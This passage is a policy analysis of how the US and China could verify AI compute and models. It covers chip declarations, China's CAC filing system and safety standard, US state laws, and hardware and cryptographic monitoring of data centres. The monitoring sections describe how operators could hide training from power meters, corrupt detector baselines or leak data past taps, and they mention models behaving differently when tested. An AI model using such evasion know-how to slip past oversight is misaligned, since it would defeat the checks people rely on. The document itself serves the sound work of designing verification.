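Lawful sales are much easier to declare, since the exporting government already has the licence and the seller has the invoice, but that trade is now shrinking. Washington agreed in 2025 to let Nvidia sell China a version of its Hopper chips, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of them under licence in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia had stopped shipping them by 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If China gets more of its new chips from Huawei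 and smugglers instead, American officials will find its total harder to check.

Beijing had itself restricted the trade. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 of the licensed H200 chips in the summer, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Reuters, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. If that is right, a declaration form that covered only mainland China would miss a stock nearly as large as the central estimate for all smuggled chips.

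China would also reveal how well its own chip industry is doing. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks fast memory. A declaration confirming that estimate would encourage Washington to keep its export controls by showing that they are working, while a much higher figure would encourage it to tighten them.

### What the United States would give away

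American companies would lose less by declaring their chips, because investors already know roughly how much they spend on them. Competitors could still learn from a full declaration how much compute each developer rents, and from notice of a large training run when to expect its next model. The armed forces and intelligence agencies would object to listing their sites. The United States could declare its military compute as a single total, but China would have no way to check the figure and might suspect that commercial work had moved to military sites.

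Daley's more basic doubt is that a country has little reason to give its rival early warning if it expects its lead to bring a lasting and decisive advantage. The United States holds most of the world's compute, so it may be in that position. However, Chinese declarations would give Washington information it lacks. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without better information on who the customers are, though it expresses hope that officials have a credible secret estimate.

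### Making a declaration easier to sign

The United States could offer an amnesty. China would declare every AI chip it holds by a fixed date, and the United States would promise not to punish the Chinese owners for buying them. Without such a promise, China would probably declare only the chips it obtained openly. American officials would then believe that perhaps a third of its chips were missing from the declaration, and would accuse China of leaving them out as soon as the agreement began.

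An amnesty would be politically difficult at the moment. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said Nvidia had complied with the export controls. The committee has authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he does not appear on 17 December. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "our national security was jeopardized", and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked why the government had let Nvidia put security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Few of these senators would want to forgive the buyers. An amnesty could also encourage new smuggling by people who expected a second one. A narrower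 promise might cover Chinese buyers but leave American prosecutors free to pursue the sellers with evidence from other sources.

Sealed declarations would postpone the most damaging disclosures. Each government would list all its AI chips and data centres, add random text to each entry so that nobody could work out the contents by guessing, and give the other government a digital fingerprint of each entry. Both would then reveal their lists in stages, perhaps starting with chip types, then a few sites chosen by the other side, and finally serial numbers.

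The seal also helps detect omissions. Suppose the United States uses satellite images to find a data centre in Gansu that China has not yet disclosed. It could ask to see the site's entry. If China produced one that matched a fingerprint, that would show the site had been on the list all along, without revealing anything about the others. If China could not, it would have broken the agreement. But each request would show China what American intelligence can find, and the check would miss any omitted site that the United States did not find.

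The mildest first step is for the two countries to exchange national totals before any list of sites. China already publishes some totals. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that a Chinese programme aimed to raise national computing capacity to 300 exaflops in 2025 (3 × 10^20 operations a second at 32-bit precision), and that the country had 633 very large or large data centres in 2023. Those figures mix AI chips with other computers, so a useful total would need separate numbers for each type of AI chip.

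A first total would prove little, since the outside estimates are so wide, but it would give later declarations something to agree with:

closing stock = opening stock + chips made + imports − exports − chips scrapped.

If China declared 2 million H100-equivalents, then made or imported 500,000 and scrapped 100,000 over the next year, it should then report 2.4 million. A report of 2.3 million would leave 100,000 unexplained. This check would not reveal chips left out of the first declaration. Those chips would matter less at the frontier as they aged, because the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But better training methods would let the same chips produce more capable models.

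Beijing would want something in return for even a modest declaration. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how exported chips were used, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. Washington could license more chips for Chinese sites that accepted such checks. That would give China a reason to declare those sites, and more of its chip supply would be recorded again. The sites Beijing most wanted to protect would probably forgo the extra chips and remain undeclared.

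## Could China's algorithm and model filings become international declarations?

A list of chips would reveal little to a rival about the models that a country's companies build with them. China already requires companies to file information about many of their AI services with the government, so Beijing could turn some of those filings into a declaration without letting foreigners into a laboratory. But officials designed the filings mainly to control what AI services show the public, and the filings omit most of what another country would want to know about a dangerous model.

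### How the two filing systems work

China set up the older system, a registry of algorithms, under rules that took effect in March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, coordinates it. The rules apply to algorithms that choose or create what users see, including those that rank search results, recommend videos or generate text. A company has to file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means it can influence what many people think or get them to act together.

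According to DigiChina's translation of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), the company submits its name, the service's form and field, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish within ten working days of launch. If the papers are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry. Filing therefore depends on whether the papers are complete, although the company must also carry out a security assessment and cooperate with inspections. A company that files false papers loses its filing and, in serious cases, pays a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000).

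In January 2023, rules on AI-generated text, voices and images extended the duty to file. They cover companies that supply the technology to other services as well as those that serve the public directly, as the law firm Han Kun explains in its overview of China's AI rules, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

The newer system covers generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators. It rests on the 2023 interim measures (in English in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023), which require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any generative service that meets the same test of public influence. The CAC has set up a separate procedure for these services. Before launch, a company applies to the CAC office in its province or city. Local officials review the papers and test the model, and the national office completes the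 filing. An app that only calls someone else's filed model goes through a lighter registration with the local office.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative services had completed a filing and 955 apps a registration, according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (国家网信办, 2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Officials are now completing more than two filings a day. Officials in Beijing, the city with the most filed models, have cut the average filing time to two months, partly by guiding companies one on one, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

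The public sees little of each file. The CAC's list gives the name of the service, the company, its province, a filing number and a date. Officials keep the assessment report, the test questions and the details of the training data, and the measures require them to protect state and commercial secrets.

The system also expanded to new kinds of service this year. In July the CAC announced the first seven filings for AI that runs on the phone itself, including Apple Intelligence, according to 新京报's *网信部门发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026). An American company's product has already gone through the Chinese procedure. Separate rules on AI companions and other human-like services took effect the same month, and the first such service completed its filing in September or October. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that China's planning agency also called for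 faster work on a general AI law.

### What the Chinese tests measure

The company tests its own model and submits the results with its filing. Since November 2025, a national standard, GB/T 45654, has set out how to do this. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard, and CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) provides a full English translation.

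The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Harm to other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
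| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate medical or financial answers |

The company has to write at least 2,000 questions that might provoke bad answers, covering all 31 risks, and update them every month. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these and judge the model's answers by hand, then draw at least 1,000 for software to judge. In each test, at least 90 per cent of the answers have to contain none of these risks.

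Two smaller sets, each with at least 500 questions, test what the model refuses to answer. It must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set, which contains questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of the second, which contains ordinary questions on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and ethnic groups. The second limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything political.

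The 31 risks do not include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a serious cyberattack or escaping human control. Some questions about weapons could fall under terrorism or violence, but the tests would show only whether the model gives a forbidden answer, not how much it knows. That knowledge matters for an open-weight model because anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away.

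The scoring would also be too lenient for dangerous knowledge. The standard requires at least 50 questions on promoting terrorism in the main set of 2,000. A model that gave bad answers to all 50 and answered the rest well would score 97.5 per cent. In the set of 500 questions to refuse, it could answer all of the required 20 on terrorism and still refuse 96 per cent overall. If the testers used the whole sets, it would pass both tests. A danger test would need a separate pass mark for each danger, and for some dangers a single useful answer should mean failure.

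Companies can also easily improve their scores. The standard suggests training the model on a bank of risky questions and then testing it again. If a company drew its final assessment from the same bank, it would be testing the model on questions used to train it.

### DeepSeek's entry as a declaration

DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models surprised American officials and investors in early 2025, is on the CAC's list, according to CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025). Its entry would supply only a small part of a declaration under the hypothetical rule on danger tests.

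| What a declaration would need | In the public entry? | In the confidential file? |
|---|---|---|
| Company and service | Yes | Yes |
| Exact version of the model | No | As it stood when the company filed |
| Sources of training data | No | Yes |
| Results of safety tests | No | Yes, for the 31 listed risks |
| Tests for weapons or loss of control | No | Not required |
| Computing used in training | No | Not required |
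| Unreleased models and internal use | No | Not required |
| Protection of the weights against theft | No | Very little |

The confidential file should be much more informative than DeepSeek's public statements. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scores the company zero on disclosure of how it acquired its training data, because DeepSeek describes its sources only in general terms, as web pages, e-books, public information and licensed material. Under the national standard, a company must keep collection records and contracts for its data, and an assessor can check samples of them.

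An entry also covers a service, and the model behind it can change many times. Under the standard, companies are supposed to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update. An American official reading the public list could not tell whether the model DeepSeek offers today is the one Chinese officials examined.

The most important omissions come from Article 2 of the interim measures, which exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could train a far more capable model without filing anything if it used the model only to speed up its own research, supplied it only to the army, or sold it as a service only to foreign customers. Publishing a model's weights may not count as providing a service either, so a company could release an open-weight model before anyone had to file for a chatbot based on it. The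 standard's security provisions mainly require companies to separate the computers that train a model from those that serve it and to look for hidden backdoors, which would do little to stop a spy from copying the weights.

### Would the filings be worth building on?

Chinese law already requires filing, and the state enforces its AI rules. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign, officials dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to Merits & Tree. Companies asked for a new kind of declaration would already know how to prepare a filing, and officials would know how to pursue missing documents.

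Chinese companies already keep many of the records a verifier would want. Under the standard, assessors draw samples, compare logs with written procedures and interview the person in charge, much as an OPCW or IAEA inspector would. If Beijing asked the same assessors to sample tests for dangerous capabilities, they would need new expertise but could use the same method.

The filings would also be easier for Beijing to accept politically, because it would be extending its own system and sending the results abroad, without having to admit inspectors or adopt American rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, supports exchanging information on incidents and methods for evaluating models, but expects China to refuse to be "folded passively" into compliance frameworks that Washington has defined alone.

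Outsiders already get some value from the lists. In *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, the consultancy Trivium China uses them to study which Chinese organisations are building generative AI. If a declaration left out a service on the CAC's own list, American officials could ask why.

The main objection is that the system exists largely to control speech. The interim measures require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and the first group in the standard includes political content that American law protects. Congress would not want to endorse this, and the First Amendment would prevent it from imposing similar tests on American companies. Negotiators could avoid much of this problem by leaving the content tests out of the international form. But they would still depend on an agency whose staff have spent years judging political speech and have much less experience with pathogens or autonomous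 hacking.

The secrecy of the files would be harder to overcome. Washington would receive a Chinese official's summary of a Chinese company's tests of its own model. The CAC may well have caught any mistakes that mattered to it, since officials try out models before approving them. But it has no reason to expose a company that broke an international rule with the government's approval, and the fine for a false filing is trivial for a large developer. An extended filing would therefore give Washington a specific statement to check but almost no evidence that it is true.

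### What American law collects

American rules come from several states and an unpublished federal framework, and they cover almost the opposite ground to China's.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its most demanding requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including models that help with biological or nuclear weapons or evade their developers' control. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, a subject on which China collects no information.

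California's law gives a company 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The company may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law does not specify which tests for danger a company must run or what score it needs, so two companies can both comply while producing results that can't be compared.

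New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act closely resembles California's law, but it shortens the incident reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. It takes effect in January 2027. An Illinois law, SB0315, takes effect the same month and adds independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois audits would come closest to the outside check that China's filings lack, although the auditors would still work under American law and for American readers.

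The US government examines some models before release under a "voluntary framework" that President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026. Officials have not published the framework, though several organisations have called for its publication and some have sued to obtain it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank critical of the administration, describes it as a secret licensing system in practice. The government has used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, so they face fewer federal restrictions in the United States than American models do.

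So American officials can read the exact pass marks that China sets for its companies, while Chinese officials can't find out what the American government tests for. That weakens the think tank's argument that the United States has mostly met the demand for proof that American companies obey the same rules, which came from the state broadcaster's account, Yuyuantantian. The post asked for public rules and third-party audits. California's rules are public, but the federal ones are secret, and the first mandatory audits are more than a year away.

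### A form both countries could fill in

The two countries could agree on a short form that each company would complete before releasing a frontier model, and every six months for models it uses only internally. Each government would collect the forms from its own companies and send them to the other. Neither country's current rules require companies to report all the information the form would cover.

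| Field | What China collects now | What American states collect now or will from January |
|---|---|---|
| Company, and an executive who signs for accuracy | Company | Company |
| Model version, with a digital fingerprint of the weights file | Name of the service and its model | Name of the model |
| Kind of use: public service, open weights or internal | Public services in mainland China | Releases, plus summaries of internal risks |
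| Size of the training run, within a broad range | Nothing | Only that it exceeds 10^26 FLOP |
| Agreed danger tests: date, result and who ran them | Content tests only | Summaries of each company's own tests |
| Protection of the weights | Very little | A general description |
| Serious incidents since the last form | Mainly illegal content | Safety incidents |

The fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the weights file, would let a government confirm that the model it was testing was the declared version. American testers could download an open-weight model, compare fingerprints and repeat the agreed tests. Many of China's best models are open-weight, so American testers could check a good part of the Chinese declarations this way from the first day. Chinese testers could not do the same with a closed American model.

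The form would have to leave out the questions used in tests for dangerous capabilities and the details of how a company protects its model weights. A company might state only which of several agreed security levels it meets.

The hardest choice would be which models to include. California's threshold looks neutral but would spare many Chinese models. A common rule of thumb estimates training FLOP as six times the number of parameters in use (the numbers in the weights that the model applies to each word fragment) times the number of word fragments in the training data. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion fragments:

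6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is about a thirtieth of the Californian threshold, so DeepSeek would not have had to file a form for the model on which it built its breakthrough. American companies would file much more often than their Chinese competitors, and Washington would object. A second trigger could cover any model that scores above an agreed mark on a test of general ability, however much compute its training used. Even with this trigger, the form would apply to a small fraction of the 1,245 services on China's list, because most of them are far from the frontier.

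### The legal changes

China could make most of the changes by ministerial order. The CAC and its partner ministries wrote the interim measures and finalized them only three months after publishing the draft in 2023. They would need to narrow the exemption in Article 2 so that it no longer covered internal use, foreign-only services or the publication of weights for frontier models. They would also have to set tests for dangerous capabilities and loss of control. China's official AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2025 discusses biological and nuclear weapons and the loss of human control, but it is guidance and does not require companies to test for these risks.

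Two of the changes in China would need more authority than ministry rules provide. Officials must keep what they learn from a company confidential, so the law would have to let them send the agreed fields abroad. Ministries can also impose only small fines through their own rules. The planned AI law could permit the transfers and set fines large enough to worry a company the size of DeepSeek or Alibaba.

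The United States would need an act of Congress. The state laws require companies to report to state offices or the public, and the Constitution bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent. A federal law would have to require the form, name an office to receive it, punish false answers and let that office share the agreed fields with China. Companies would insist that the law also protect everything else they submit from public-records requests. An American version would probably take longer than a Chinese one, and a later Congress could repeal it.

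The administration could start sooner by publishing the June framework and asking companies to complete the form voluntarily. Beijing would have reason to call that unequal, since Chinese companies would be legally required to file and American companies could stop at any time. Washington could reply that China's requirement covers the wrong risks. Each side could fix the gap in its own system without waiting for the other, because American companies would gain from knowing what the government tests for, and China's regulator has its own reasons to want to know whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

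## Can devices check how chips are used without exposing the models?

A company could put the fingerprint of a tested model on its release form and then run a different model in its data centre. Devices inside or beside the racks could in principle detect the substitution without showing anyone the weights. Several techniques for doing this have worked in laboratory tests, mostly on single chips or small models, but nobody has yet shown that they work across a whole data centre whose operator is trying to cheat. Neither country has much reason to trust monitoring equipment that the other built, and this problem may be harder to solve than the engineering.

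### Three ways to record what chips do

To find out what an American data centre is running, Chinese inspectors could use records signed by the AI chips, fingerprints of the network traffic, or measurements of the chips' power use.

| Technique | What it records | What the inspectors read | What stays with the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The code, model and data that the chip used | A signed certificate with fingerprints in place of the contents | Weights, data and code |
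| Network taps | Data passing along the cables | Fingerprints, and later a yes or no on the pieces they select | The data itself |
| Power sensors | The current a chip draws, many times a second | The readings, or only an alarm | Weights, data and code |

When a chip with the right security features starts up, it checks that its basic software is an approved version. It then runs the job in protected memory that the data centre's operator can't read or change, a technique called confidential computing. Finally, it uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a certificate, which might state that a model with a certain fingerprint produced a certain answer. Baker and colleagues expect this technique to offer the clearest view of what a chip did, and a limited open-source version exists.

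The certificate is only as reliable as the chip. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that current versions give limited protection against physical attacks on the chip. These versions are also impractical for the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

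Network taps don't depend on the AI chips being honest. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The check would work as follows:

1. A device on the cable computes a fingerprint of the data passing through.
2. The fingerprint travels to the inspectors along an optical fibre. A simple splitter in the fibre gives the company an identical copy of the signal, so that it can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
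3. The company stores the original data for as long as the agreement requires.
4. The inspectors later pick some fingerprints at random, and the company takes the matching data to a guarded computing facility.
5. Computers there repeat the work and report only whether it matches the company's declaration.

The device on the cable also uses random numbers that both sides help generate to reset details of the traffic that could carry hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

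Taps at the boundary would stop the results of a hidden job from leaving the data centre, but they wouldn't stop the job from running. Baker and colleagues also propose sampling the traffic between servers, or even between individual chips. They say it is still an unsolved problem to prove from that traffic that a group of chips did the declared work and nothing else.

The third technique uses a sensor on a chip's power supply. The current rises and falls in a different pattern when the chip is training a model than when it is answering users' questions, so inspectors can look for training that the company hasn't declared. They can also compare the total energy used with what the declared work should have needed.

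Even these readings could reveal details of a model. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that researchers have recovered details of a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. A company might therefore insist that a sealed computer analyse the readings on site and pass on only alarms.

### Repeating a sample of the work

A record is useful only if somebody can test it. One way to do this is re-execution, in which a trusted computer repeats randomly chosen pieces of the declared work. Under the imagined rule on danger tests, it might rerun a user's question on the tested model's weights and compare the result with the answer the user received. For a training run, it would start from a saved copy of the partly trained model, repeat a short stretch of training and compare the result with the next saved copy.

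The inspectors need surprisingly few samples. Suppose 1 per cent of the pieces are false. Each random check then has a 0.99 chance of landing on an honest piece, and the chance that 300 independent checks find at least one false piece is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951,

or about 95 per cent. The number of checks doesn't grow with the data centre, so 300 work as well for a billion pieces as for a million. It does grow as the false share shrinks. When 0.1 per cent of records are false, 3,200 checks find at least one with a probability of 96 per cent, as Cankaya and colleagues calculate.

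The 95 per cent chance holds only if the list of pieces is complete, as in the earlier example of 40 training jobs, and the inspectors pick at random. The company also has to finalise its records before it learns which pieces they will pick. Finally, the trusted computer has to recognise every false piece. If it recognises only 80 per cent of them, the chance of catching the company falls to about 91 per cent.

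The computer must also accept honest pieces. If it wrongly rejects one in 1,000, an honest company has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that an agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every technical fault as cheating. If they excused every mismatch as a fault, the checks would deter nobody. The paper proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends with a finding of error or malice.

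Sampling works best against large-scale violations. A company that served an untested model to a large share of its users would soon fail a check. But if only one in a million pieces of a data centre's work involved the untested model, 300 checks would have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it, however dangerous it was.

Until recently, honest work could easily fail to match when it was rerun. AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, which sometimes leads a model to choose a different word. *DiFR* (2025) presents a method that tolerates these differences. The method compares each word fragment in the answer with what a trusted copy of the model would have produced from the same random starting number. In tests, it distinguished a model from a more compressed version of itself almost perfectly within 300 word fragments. A variant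 that also used short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations needed only two fragments.

It may even be possible to demand an exact match. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit when the hardware, software and number of requests handled together stayed the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Most of the conditions needed for a match rarely change, so the company would only have to record one extra whole number for each step of the calculation. An earlier method for repeatable results slowed the chips by about 20 per cent, although the Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal overhead from its own version.

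Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of four Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100. Most of the tests covered parts of a model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. Software that imitates a chip is also much slower than the chip. Still, a Chinese inspector could run such a program on a computer built in China to check an Nvidia chip's calculations.

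### What the tests have found

Two reports in 2025 assessed how close these techniques were to use. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but probably could after a few years of serious effort. States would have to install special-purpose devices in data centres and build a separate computing facility that both sides had verified.

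Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified but also listed much unfinished work. Nobody had suitable taps and sensors, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, or a reliable way to predict how much power a declared job should use. They noted that checks relying on people, such as interviews and protection for whistleblowers, could start sooner. The two reports are compatible because Oxford's "few years" assumes that somebody does the work Baker and colleagues listed.

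Researchers have made the most measurable progress with power sensors. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that still no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raised false alarms. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured that rate using 23.4 hours of recordings from one Nvidia H200.

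Kimpson's detector learned only what the declared work looked like, which in this test meant answering requests and sitting idle. It then flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught at least 99.9 per cent of five-second stretches of forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Earlier detectors that learned from examples of training did much worse against some unfamiliar disguises, catching only 43 per cent in one case.

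One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip. At the same rate, 100,000 chips with separate monitors would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before reacting. The test model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it.

The detector's main weakness is the reference recording of honest work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. If they leave out a legitimate kind of work, the detector raises alarms almost constantly, so the mistake is obvious. If the operator corrupts the recording, the detector can miss hidden training. Inspectors can test the detector with known training, but that exposes only some of these faults.

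Power readings are much worse at measuring how much computing a chip has done. The energy an arithmetic operation uses depends on the numbers, their format and the chip's settings, so different amounts of work can produce the same reading. Kimpson and colleagues calculated the maximum hidden work that a power meter could fail to rule out, as a share of a machine's capacity for its declared type of work. On Nvidia A100s, the worst case was 116 per cent. The figure can exceed 100 because the hidden work can use less precise arithmetic, which chips do faster. In practice, they managed to hide at least 41 per cent.

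The ceiling on hidden computing fell to 5.9 per cent when inspectors had every advantage considered in the analysis, including the right to repeat the declared work under observed conditions. If the same percentages held for a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the owner could hide a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month at 41 per cent, or in around 200 days at 5.9 per cent. Power meters are therefore useful alongside re-execution but would be a poor substitute for it.

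A hidden job also has to store its results somewhere, so inspectors could ask a company to erase its machines' memory and prove it has done so. The machine fills its memory with numbers calculated from a starting value that the inspectors supply. The inspectors then ask for the numbers at random locations, and the machine has to answer faster than it could recalculate them. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, which reports tests by an engineering firm, estimates that this would take 43 minutes for one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, without wiping the disks. One wipe a day would take up about 3 per cent of the machine's time. A wipe that included the disks could take more than 24 hours.

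Two larger pilots are under way. In one, Amodo is fitting a rack of H200s with network taps and using *DiFR* to rerun samples of the work, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. This rig comes closest to covering the whole chain from recording to re-execution, but Amodo's description gives no error rates or overhead figures.

In the other pilot, the start-up Lucid Computing is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers that handle real work at a government-funded research institute in Europe. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* explains that the institute sets the test plan, which Lucid doesn't review beforehand, and runs the attacks on the system. The two agreed on rules for publication before testing began, and Lucid has promised to include failures. Lucid has not yet reported any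 results, but outside attackers should produce more convincing figures than a developer testing its own device.

### Whose equipment?

In July 2025 the CAC, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a backdoor. Nvidia had designed the H20 for sale to China under American export rules. Some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location, and the regulator said it was concerned about tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor.

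American export rules introduced in January 2026 require certain chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), this requirement added to Chinese concern that someone might tamper with the chips on the way.

Beijing would have two reasons to worry about an agreement that relied on records signed by Nvidia chips. Washington might have arranged for chips in American data centres to sign false records, and the security features that sign the records might give Washington a way into Chinese data centres. American officials would have similar doubts about records signed by Huawei's chips.

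Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple monitoring devices, publish the design, and perhaps develop it together. This could work for a current sensor or a basic network tap, which engineers on both sides could understand completely. It would be much harder for an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors. Publishing a design also doesn't prove that the installed device matches it.

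Each country could check for tampering by choosing some devices at random and taking them apart. Suppose someone has altered 50 sensors in a batch of 1,000. Engineers who dismantle 60 have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50, if they can recognise the alteration. If only one sensor in the batch has been altered, their chance is 6 per cent, and one may be enough to steal a secret. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single method of inspecting chips gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

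Each country could instead rely only on processors it has built itself. Cankaya's system overview takes this approach, treating any chip from the other side as untrustworthy even after inspection. A splitter in the cable would send the same light to both countries' devices, which would compute fingerprints separately and compare them. The two sides would need to inspect the splitter together, but it contains no processor and is much easier to examine than a chip. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

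Re-execution could follow the same principle. China might supply and guard the computer that repeats an American company's work, while the company controls every cable and person leaving the room. The company's weights would then be inside a machine built by a rival. If the company limited the machine's output to 1,000 bits a second, copying out a one-terabyte file of weights would take about 250 years, but a short description of a valuable training method could leak in seconds. The company would therefore need a much tighter limit, ideally a single yes or no for each check.

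Separate devices look more promising than shared chips because neither country has to prove that its chips can be trusted. But the devices depend on locked rooms, guards and regular inspections of the wiring, so each government would still have to let the other's people into the building.

Chinese engineers would also need to take part early. About 40 people met in Berkeley, California, to plan verification for AI treaties, and largely agreed on a system that does not depend on trusting either side's chips. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that they thought mainland China had essentially no research community working on AI verification for treaties. If American and European researchers finish the design alone, Beijing may treat it as one more framework that others have defined for China.

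### The case for cryptographic proof

Dong Ting, a Chinese scholar at Tsinghua University, has publicly argued for joint work of this kind. Dong sees a deadlock in which Beijing can't separate American safety tests from the interests of the American companies whose models they are based on, and Washington gets little reassurance from a Chinese pledge that outsiders can't check. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) proposes building the means of checking first, as arms control did during the Cold War, instead of waiting for trust.

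Dong wants AI systems to keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could then prove facts about those records to outsiders without revealing weights or data. Scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere would decide together which abilities to test and what evidence to require. Dong accepts that governments will keep arguing about red lines, and that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

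Dong describes a technique called a zero-knowledge proof. A company first commits to a fingerprint of its weights. When the model answers a question, the company calculates a proof that those weights produced that answer. A Chinese official could check the proof on a Chinese computer without seeing the weights or trusting the American chip that generated the proof. This would avoid much of the dispute over equipment and keep the weights out of a rival's machine.

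Modern cryptography can in principle check how chips are used without exposing the models. Dong writes that it can "already" do this, but the proofs still take a great deal of computation for large models. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, call the computational overhead of existing systems prohibitive. The AViD workshop summary, however, reports that researchers have narrowed the gap to practical use over the past two years and that real-time proofs for frontier models are becoming plausible.

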